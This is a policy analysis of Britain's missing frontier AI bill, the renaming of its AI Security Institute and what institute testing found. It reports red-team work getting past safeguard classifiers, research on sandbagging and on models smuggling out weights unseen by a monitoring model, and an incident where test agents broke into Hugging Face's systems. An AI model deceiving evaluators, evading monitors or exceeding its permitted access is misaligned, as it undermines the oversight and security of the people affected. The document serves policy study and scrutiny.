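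The guardrails on openness and independent checks are close to what Kyle promised in 2024 to put into British law. Burnham hopes to agree them with other governments in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. For now, companies' cooperation remains voluntary.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It will be responsible for both promoting AI and managing it safely, as DSIT once was. The only bill he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security duties for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules could limit the damage from an AI-enabled attack, but they don't give AISI the right to test the model that made the attack possible.

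### Was there no room in the timetable?

Any explanation for the missing bill has to fit the order of events. The table shows the bill's history alongside the government's dealings with companies and Washington.

| Date | The bill | Companies and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Kyle promises a statutory code | Kyle visits American AI companies |
| July to December 2024 | Ministers promise legislation but introduce none | Donald Trump wins the American election in November |
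| January and February 2025 | Labour sources report a delay until at least summer | Britain declines to sign the Paris summit declaration and signs a memorandum with Anthropic |
| July to September 2025 | No bill | Britain signs with OpenAI, then agrees the Tech Prosperity Deal with Washington |
| December 2025 | No bill | Britain signs with Google DeepMind |
| July 2026 | No bill | Burnham becomes prime minister |
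| November 2026 | Burnham proposes international guardrails | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

A new government has more bills than it can pass at once, so a shortage of parliamentary time could explain why no frontier AI bill appeared in 2024. Time was probably not the main obstacle after that, because ministers went ahead with other technology laws. They passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025 after a long dispute between the Commons and the Lords. They also used the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in 2026, to seek powers over AI chatbots that fell outside Britain's online safety law.

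The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. The government proposed 64 amendments to it, some of which would create new controls on high-risk technology suppliers. Tarassenko's amendments on AISI offered ministers a way to legislate without finding time for a separate bill. A right to test models might take only a few clauses, though a full regime for frontier AI would need more.

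### Did the copyright dispute hold it up?

The government was also in a dispute over copyright. Newspapers and the creative industries were campaigning against its proposal to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works. The consultation on that proposal closed on the day Computing reported the delay to the AI bill. Ministers might reasonably have wanted to settle this dispute before starting another involving the same AI companies.

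But the copyright dispute explains more of the delay after June 2025 than before it. The bill that ministers were preparing in 2024 was about testing, and a duty to submit models for testing does not depend on who owns the training data. That bill had also missed its first date by the time the copyright consultation was properly under way. In June 2025, Kyle planned to deal with both subjects in one bill, which made the safety duties wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries. Ministers could have avoided this by keeping the narrower bill.

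The copyright dispute is also partly connected to the government's general wish to attract AI companies to Britain. Its proposal would have given developers something they wanted at the expense of British publishers and artists.

### Did ministers think a law would be premature?

Ministers may simply have changed their minds about whether Britain needs the bill. Narayan gave the fullest account of the government's reasoning in February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He said that static regulation may suit AI badly, and that officials can regulate a particular harm better than a general technology. Existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety already apply to AI, and AISI provides an understanding of models before their release.

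Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block the deployment of a dangerous AI system. He could point only to conditions on automated decision-making in the 2025 data law, and said most other regulators check compliance after release. When Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet.

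If this belief is sincere, one would expect ministers to act when they find a specific gap, and to some extent they did. They sought the powers over chatbots after considering how children might come to harm. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also supported relying on existing law, telling the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". But that view concerns data protection and has little bearing on a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

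A government that relies on filling gaps would also be expected to look for them. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether it had. In 2023, her committee's predecessor had requested an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had promised legislation to close any that existed. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of this kind. He mentioned regular reviews within each field and his own contact with civil society groups, but could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked for gaps.

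Onwurah then asked whether the government planned to give AISI a legal basis. Narayan answered that AISI's access to models before release was unmatched worldwide, and that he had seen no reason to think changing its design would improve this. He promised to keep the question under review.

Voluntary access could count against a law without anyone threatening Narayan, because he could cite it as evidence that compulsion was unnecessary. His argument is reasonable while companies keep cooperating, but it does not address what happens if they stop or if someone else stops them. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, told Narayan that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models.

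Narayan also told the February hearing that discussion at an AI summit he had just attended in India had moved from abstract, long-term dangers to harms that people experience now, and he welcomed the change. A minister who thinks this way will naturally put child safety ahead of frontier models. But in November Burnham warned of systems that might soon improve themselves beyond human control, which is a frontier danger, and he still announced no frontier bill. If ministers had been waiting for evidence of danger, they should have given the bill higher priority after their own warning.

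The remaining part of the argument is that a national law would achieve little. Most leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which the business committee describes as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain can't supervise a training run in California, but it could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Australia, which also depends on foreign developers, has decided to legislate.

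### Did Washington put ministers off?

Trump's election better explains the timing. He won in November 2024, shortly before the bill was first expected, and rolled back his predecessor's AI safety measures after taking office in January. At the Paris AI summit in February, his vice-president, JD Vance, warned governments against an approach to AI that would deter innovators. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain signed its memorandum with Anthropic the same week. The reports that the AI bill would be delayed appeared later that month.

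Computing attributed the delay to fears of a backlash from the new US administration. City AM reported that ministers were reconsidering their approach in light of American deregulation. The two reports probably aren't independent. Computing credited its quotations to The Guardian, and City AM's account is similar enough that both may rest on the same unnamed Labour sources.

The Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 is weaker evidence of American pressure than critics sometimes suppose. It was signed seven months after the reported postponement, so it can't have caused the delay. It also isn't legally binding, and a government could sign it and still require safety tests. But it would have given Britain more to lose from a dispute with Washington. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025 in an argument over wider trade barriers, which showed ministers that it was willing to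 use technology cooperation as leverage.

At the February 2026 hearing, Russell Rook, a Labour peer, raised rumours that Britain's eagerness for the deal was drawing it away from other countries on AI. Narayan called the United States a key ally and listed his meetings with the Indian, Australian, French and Norwegian governments. Neither mentioned the missing bill in this exchange.

The change of prime minister partly tests this explanation. If Starmer's wish to stay close to Trump was the main obstacle, the bill should have had a better chance under a leader with a different view. Burnham's team was worried about a model of AI growth centred on the United States, according to a Financial Times report that Byrne cited in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a transcript of evidence from 8 July. Five months later there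 was still no bill. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Burnham took some time to become interested in AI, he kept and promoted Narayan, and Washington still opposed strict rules.

### Did the hope of investment come first?

The bill missed its first target date, Christmas 2024, before Britain had signed a memorandum with any AI company. Ministers signed the Anthropic agreement on 13 February 2025, so the signing cannot explain that delay, although officials must have been discussing the agreement for some time by then.

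Ministers had been courting investment for much longer. Kyle promised the statutory code in February 2024, at the start of a week-long trip to the United States to meet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. On arrival he said Labour would "give companies the certainty needed to invest in our country". Once in office, Labour classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. At an investment summit in October 2024, Starmer promised to remove bureaucracy that blocked investment and said he wanted regulators to take growth seriously.

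In January 2025, the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, because ministers wanted it to do more to support growth. His interim successor, Doug Gurr, had once run Amazon's British business. The change did not directly concern the testing of AI models, and it does not show that Amazon or any other company asked for it. But it happened weeks before the first AI memorandum, so the government was already willing to replace a regulator's chair for the sake of growth before it had any partnership to protect.

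Labour was at first willing to regulate AI companies while courting them. In February 2024 Kyle presented a binding code and new investment as parts of the same plan, since clear rules could reassure investors. A year later, according to the Labour sources, ministers feared that such rules would drive investors away. By then Labour was in government and needed growth, and the American administration was promising investors fewer rules. Peter Mandelson, Britain's ambassador in Washington, was drafting proposals to make Britain the main base for American AI investment abroad. The wish for investment is hard to separate from the wish to please Washington, because the companies and the money were mostly American.

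When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, Narayan began his reply with growth zones and access to computing power, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). This is only a modest sign that he gave priority to this investment, because he was partly answering an MP's question about growth. His department published the Google DeepMind memorandum the next day.

In July 2026 he told the business committee that one of his first acts as minister had been to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips to be placed in Britain. He also claimed that faster planning and other help had supported more than £28 billion of private investment in AI Growth Zones, with almost no public money. He argued that Britain had to secure enough foreign chips first so that it could later spread its purchases among suppliers and build some of the technology itself, a progression he called a "ladder of strategic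 leverage". If Britain passed a frontier AI law now, it would be on the lowest step of that ladder, where it needs the foreign suppliers more than they need Britain.

Ministers also meet these companies often. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, told the same hearing about round tables at 10 Downing Street with large companies that sell AI services, held to help smaller firms adopt the technology. On the weekend before his November statement, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to call OpenAI's Sam Altman. He asked Amodei and Hassabis how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Both men know the technology, so the questions were sensible, but asking them also gave two companies that a future law would probably cover an early say in its contents.

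Every quarter, British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. An entry usually gives the organisation, the date and a few words on the purpose. Counting the entries would show which companies ministers meet, and how often compared with campaigners and academics. It would not show whether a company complained about the frontier AI bill.

OpenAI's withdrawal from its British data-centre project is some evidence against the idea that light regulation keeps investors. After two years without the bill, Britain had no frontier AI law when the company withdrew, so the rules it objected to cannot have included one. Ministers could still have concluded that investors are so sensitive to rules that adding more would be reckless.

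On the public evidence, fear of losing American investment and goodwill is the most likely reason for the February 2025 postponement. It fits the dates better than copyright or parliamentary time, and people inside the Labour Party gave it as the reason at the time. But the case depends on unnamed sources who disagree about whether a draft existed. The explanation holds even if no company asked ministers to delay, in which case this would be structural dependence rather than regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The memoranda came too late to have started the delay, but from February 2026 Narayan was citing AISI's existing access as a reason not to give it legal powers.

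## Did renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute soften its work?

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The change came days after the Paris AI summit, and critics saw it as another sign that ministers were retreating from AI safety. The institute has published its remit, research plans and grant calls since 2023, so outsiders can check what changed.

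The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study such crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A biased model treats people differently because of characteristics such as sex, race or class. The release also announced the memorandum with Anthropic and credited it to the government's new Sovereign AI unit rather than to AISI.

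Kyle said in the release that AISI's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A spokesperson for his department went further, saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

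### The critics' reading

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, linked the renaming to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. He thought the government was moving away from safety towards national security and leaving out harms it had promised to tackle. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes his concern about AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He treated these dangers as present, pointing to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

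Others saw the renaming as agreement with Washington. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) noted that JD Vance had told the Paris summit he was not there to talk about AI safety. Donald Trump had also just cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, which included protections for civil liberties. Meyer concluded that AISI no longer covered risks to society and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control.

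Some people wanted a much bigger change in the opposite direction. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (Center for Data Innovation, 2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. Kyle did not make that change, which would have turned a body that looks for dangers into one that promotes the technology.

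### Bias was a priority, but not for long

The department's claim that bias had never been a priority is wrong. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" in a box headed "Evaluation priorities", along with privacy harms, manipulation, misuse and loss of control. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute, his government promised it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI (UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

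AISI did some of this work. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, describes a test in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. The researchers varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs while keeping interests and personality the same. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. AISI also repeated an earlier academic study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

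In the same document, AISI said it would next focus on psychological effects and AI's influence on people's beliefs. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced its first published results from testing models in May 2024, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. In October, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave examples of AISI's work on "societal impacts", such as testing whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs or give them harmful advice, but did not mention bias among them. AISI may have continued some bias research without announcing it, but the subject had lost its prominence before Trump won the November election.

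Kyle's claim about AISI's work was therefore roughly accurate for early 2025, though it misdescribed what the institute had originally promised to do. His announcement still mattered because it made it harder for AISI to return to the subject if a worrying model appeared. As a minister, he had told the public and Parliament that the subject was not the institute's job.

### What stayed and what grew

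AISI published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after the announcement. The agenda names six areas of risk and describes most of them in detail, though AISI withheld its plans for chemistry, biology and some other sensitive work. The table compares the agenda with what AISI and ministers published earlier.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | A priority in 2023, with tests published in early 2024 | Ruled out by ministers and missing from the agenda |
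| Privacy harms | A priority in 2023 | No longer a subject of its own |
| Manipulation of people | A priority, and prominent by late 2024 | A separate research area |
| Jobs and wider effects on society | Invited topics for research grants | Part of a new research area |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Central to testing | Still central |
| Other crime | Little separate work | A new team |
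| Loss of human control | A priority | More research and more grants |

Birtwistle was right about bias but too pessimistic about jobs. The agenda's new area, "societal resilience", includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. It also covers overreliance on AI, the effects of large-scale spread of AI-generated content, and AI in critical national infrastructure. AISI said it would concentrate on uses of AI that people cannot necessarily control or consent to. That could include some discriminatory systems, such as software that sorts benefit applications, but the agenda does not mention discrimination.

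Misinformation was a prominent topic when AISI opened its Systemic Safety Grants in October 2024. The grants fund research on how AI affects the systems around it, rather than on the models themselves. The call for applications, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, invited work on AI-generated misinformation, critical infrastructure and the labour market. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), a guide for applicants, used misinformation to illustrate which projects were eligible. Training a model to be more factual would not qualify, but studying how to build users' trust in legitimate digital material could. AISI still listed the programme on its grants page after the institute changed its name.

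Meyer mistakenly reported that AISI had turned away from the danger of losing control of AI, although he had reason to suspect it. He first published his article before Kyle spoke in Munich, and the press release did not mention the danger. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing oversight of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen.

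This work then expanded. The agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether a model has the skills to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model tries to smuggle out the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing a legitimate job and without alerting another model monitoring it. AISI also set out research on control, which means restricting and monitoring a model that might have harmful aims, and on alignment, which means trying to prevent a model from having such aims. AISI (2026) reports that by February 2026 its grant programme had chosen 60 alignment projects, and that AISI and its partners had put together £27 million for the programme.

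The criminal misuse team started more slowly. AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle money from an employer without the auditors noticing. They put these to several models and used another model to classify each answer as substantial help, little help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only text and a single exchange, whereas a real criminal could keep asking. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that in July 2025 AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work.

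### Who looks for bias now?

Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias if AISI did not, and had no answer when he published. Kyle replied indirectly in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

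Neither clearly replaces what AISI had done. Helping a company or university make a recruitment tool fairer does not show the government whether the newest general-purpose model gives poorer teenagers worse career advice. In his letter, Kyle did not name a public body that would run such tests on frontier models, or say that AISI's bias tests would move elsewhere.

Regulators can use equality and data protection law against some discrimination after it happens, but they cannot test AI systems before release, as Parliament's human rights committee complained. A woman rejected by an employer's software may have a legal claim if she finds out why. Government tests could warn people before many employers buy the same software, and AISI has the staff and computing power to run them.

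AISI could reasonably leave bias to others, because universities can study it in models that are already on sale, while research on biological weapons may require secret information that only governments have. A further reason is that officials who decide what a fair answer looks like make political judgements, as Kyle implied when he said that AISI's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". But some research on bias does not require such judgements. In the career test, AISI measured how much a model's advice changed with the parents' jobs, and it could publish that without deciding how much difference the law should allow.

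### Did AISI become easier on companies?

AISI could have narrowed its subjects and still tested companies just as strictly on the rest. Its published plans do not suggest that its testing became less strict. The May 2025 agenda includes testing models before and after release, attacking the safeguards meant to stop them from helping criminals, and researching "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test to hide what it can do. Kyle told AISI to test models from any country, whether or not the developer had made them openly available, which should include more models that AISI can test without a company's permission.

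Kyle also assured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access". AISI never had the power to block a product, so this was not a concession.

Outsiders cannot fully check whether scrutiny stayed as strict, because AISI keeps many of its results secret. Before it was renamed, it published only some of them, to protect commercial and security information. In Munich, Kyle said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. More secrecy may be sensible when a test shows how to break into a power station, but it also makes it harder to notice if AISI describes a partner's faults too gently.

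Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate military uses of frontier models. But in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) warned against using "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" to declare the models ready too soon, and said that evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. Kyle had told the Munich audience that AISI's research was rooted in its partnerships with companies. This was already the case before the name changed, so the partnerships don't show that testing became weaker, but Khlaaf's objection remains unanswered.

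Critics have better evidence in what happened to AISI's promised legal powers. In November 2024, AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. They called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" to make AI safer over the long term. Three months later, Kyle did not mention the plan in his speech, his press release or his letter to Onwurah. AISI did not lose any existing powers, but ministers stopped talking about the change that its leaders thought would make it more independent.

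### Did a company cause the change?

No public evidence shows that Anthropic or any other company asked ministers to rename AISI or drop bias from its remit. The same press release announced the memorandum and the new name, which may raise suspicion but is little evidence that one led to the other. AISI had reduced its attention to bias months before Britain signed the memorandum. Companies may have benefited, since AISI would no longer publish embarrassing findings about bias in their models, but that alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture.

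Wider influence from the industry is harder to rule out. Leung came from OpenAI, and by 2026 AISI also had a chief scientist and a research director who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. People with this background may find runaway AI more urgent or interesting than discrimination, which would fit the cultural capture that James Kwak described among bank regulators. But the research director, Chris Summerfield, was an Oxford neuroscientist who had taken charge of AISI's work on societal impacts in early 2024. AISI also added research on jobs, so its leaders had not lost interest in harms to ordinary people. They may have thought that a small government team should work on the dangers that could kill the most people.

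Pressure from Washington, or a wish to please it, more likely explains the wording of the announcement. Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech, which AISI's founding paper had never included among its evaluation priorities. That makes more sense as reassurance to people worried about officials policing speech, and Vance had criticised AI safety efforts in Paris earlier that week. The American campaign group ARI also linked the new name to Vance's speech. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who said that the title above the door might change "but the work needs to go on", and most of the institute's work did continue.

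## What have governments learned from access to AI companies' models, and has it improved regulation?

AISI kept testing the companies' models after it was renamed, and defenders of partnership rely heavily on the results. AISI's publications show that it learned a great deal, but it is much harder to find a binding rule that this knowledge improved.

### Why officials might need the companies' help

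A developer's engineers know how they trained a model, how early versions behaved and which dangerous requests its safeguards failed to catch. An official with a customer's account sees only the finished product. If it refuses to explain how to make a poison, the official can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters for regulation because a model that has the knowledge could reveal it if the safeguards fail.

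AI companies can help officials measure what a model knows separately from how well its safeguards work, by giving them a version that tries to help with any request. OpenAI gave AISI such versions of its models, which it does not sell, in 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary of the work.

Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to the business publication Inc. Russia's account of the letter that AISI's directors sent to Andy Burnham in November 2026. A government that waits until it can buy a model will learn about it late or not at all.

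Officials who know little about AI may write rules that don't work as intended. A law that names a particular test can be out of date before it comes into force. A law that forbids models to discuss weaknesses in computer networks might hinder some criminals, but it would also stop a hospital's security staff from using models to look for weaknesses in their own network. Officials who have watched the models at work are more likely to foresee such problems.

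Cooperation can also be quick. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It would probably have taken longer if an official had needed to issue a formal order and wait for the company's lawyers to answer.

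### Cooperation backed by penalties

The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of this kind of cooperation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company fails to respond. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, officials talk to the company and advise it. Higher up, they can issue warnings and then seek civil or criminal penalties, and at the top they can suspend or revoke the company's licence.

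The penalties give companies a reason to be honest when officials are only talking to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company saves 5 by hiding a fault, and that the regulator is sure to find out. If the regulator then treats the company more harshly, and this costs the company 2 a year, the gain is gone within three years, so a company that plans to stay in business longer does better to admit the fault. If the regulator can do nothing harsher than talk, the company keeps the 5.

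Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that the conditions that help officials and companies cooperate make capture easier. Cooperation develops when the same people deal with each other for years and officials have the discretion to forgive honest mistakes. But officials can also use that discretion to forgive things they shouldn't, in order to keep a pleasant relationship or earn a favour. Rotating staff or limiting their discretion would reduce the risk, but it would damage the trust that cooperation depends on. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed including a third party, such as a public interest group, in the regulator's dealings with companies.

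AISI only partly fits the theory. It has long relationships with the companies and wide discretion over what to test and publish, but it works entirely at the base of the pyramid. Although it can embarrass a company by publishing a fault, it has no penalties to escalate to. *Responsive Regulation* therefore offers less support for Britain's approach than it may seem to. Narayan cited AISI's good access as a reason to keep its design unchanged, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite thought cooperation works best when the regulator has strong powers and rarely needs them.

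### What AISI found

AISI began testing models in November 2023, more than a year before Britain signed its first memorandum, and Anthropic agreed in that memorandum only to continue research already under way. AISI's results are therefore evidence for the value of access in general. It is unclear how much the memoranda added to that access.

The most practical results concern safeguards. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and CAISI. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. The two institutes tested several versions of these classifiers and found ways past them. Anthropic changed the design of the system as well as individual filters, and used the findings to improve how it monitors misuse and responds to incidents.

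AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI changed its products, how it enforces its usage policies and how it trains its classifiers. Whittaker's summary relies on what the companies and AISI chose to disclose, so it may omit faults that a company did not fix. But the companies had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products. They might have found some of these weaknesses without help, but probably not all, since AISI and CAISI were testing safeguards that the companies had already built and checked.

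In December 2025 AISI gave a broader picture in its first public overview, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It drew on tests of more than 30 models, including some open-source ones, and published combined results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The main results appear in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*:

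- Models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and at about 50% in 2025, when one model also completed a task that can require ten years' experience.
- Models completed software tasks that take an hour more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier.
- In biology and chemistry, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.
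- AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safeguards of one generation of models, and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

The safeguards had improved, but AISI could still get past them in every system it tested. The 40-fold figure measures how long AISI's own experts took. Criminals may have less skill or more patience, so the figure doesn't translate directly into a fall in crime. The government said the results of AISI's controlled tests were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world danger.

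AISI also estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had cut this estimate to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. At the earlier rate, the length nearly triples in a year, while doubling every five months increases it more than fivefold. Legislators could use these estimates to decide how often officials should revise legally required tests.

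AISI was more reassuring about models acting on their own. In the 2025 tests it saw early signs of the abilities they would need to do so, but no model behaved harmfully or spontaneously. Seven months after the report, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that officials may be able to rely on a reassuring result only briefly, though it does not prove AISI wrong, because AISI had not claimed to predict the future.

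Access was probably most valuable in the case of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. Nobody could buy Mythos and test it, so without access the British government would have had to rely on the company's own claims. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. It found Mythos substantially more capable of attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Around that time, AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

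### Did AISI spare its partners?

On 1 December 2026 AISI published an awkward finding for OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model devised attack tactics that AISI had never seen in its tests. AISI had planned to use the test for several months, but Henry de Zoete, one of its directors, said models had got past the test's obstacles the first time AISI tried them.

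OpenAI had started selling the model to the public two weeks earlier, and Britain was still recovering from an AI-assisted attack on its benefits system. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, agreed that the tested models lacked the barriers in public versions, but warned that some British business networks might now be at risk. AISI had publicly linked a partner's current product to a new danger, which a body captured by the industry would have been unlikely to do.

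AISI's staff have also been blunt about other partners. According to the New York Times report in The Indian Express, they said they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They had also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

But AISI has avoided publishing a ranking of how well each developer's safeguards work, which might hurt a company more than any other finding. It found that protection varied between companies but combined their results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A finding that a company's model is exceptionally good at hacking worries the public, but it also advertises the model's ability. The company would get no such benefit from a finding that a rival's safeguards are better. AISI has a good security reason to withhold a ranking, since criminals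 could use it to choose which product to try first. But AISI would also withhold one if it were protecting its access to models, and outsiders can't tell which reason matters more.

### The letter to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) most serious warning concerns the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the warning in a letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the next day, describes how companies already use AI agents to write code and run experiments, while people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If the process needed no human intervention, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement.

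The directors were much surer about present weaknesses than about the future. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times quotes the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read out this caveat to MPs, but also spoke of a "dangerous tipping point", which sounds more definite than the letter.

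Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the evidence. The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely on its own.

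The companies produced much of the data behind these figures through their own internal assessments, as AISI acknowledged. Six days' worth of agents' work is a measure of quantity, and a researcher may discard much of it. The directors also listed factors that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where outside specialists disagreed about how far automation would go.

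The directors' concern applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

Privileged access contributed less to this warning than to the Mythos findings. Anthropic had already published its 26% figure in September, so anyone could have used it. AISI contributed its experience of testing safeguards, which supports the firmest part of the letter. The letter is about how companies train and create their best models, the stage of development that most worries AISI's directors. AISI knows less about this stage than any other, because as of May 2026 its researchers did not receive information about it. In September, ARI and the other American campaign groups also complained that companies had not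 been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

The letter is only modest evidence that AISI is independent of the companies. AISI's directors showed some independence by telling the prime minister that their partners were on a potentially dangerous course. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on governments to "pace the frontier" two months earlier, so not every partner wanted to suppress the warning.

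### Did the knowledge change any rule?

AISI's tests led companies to change their products, and its findings reached ministers quickly. On 15 April 2026, two ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger new models posed to their computer systems. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), explained that AI was becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The government's announcement of the letter cited AISI's analysis of Mythos. Anthropic had announced the danger itself, so ministers would have heard about the model anyway, but AISI gave them a second opinion from people who were not selling it.

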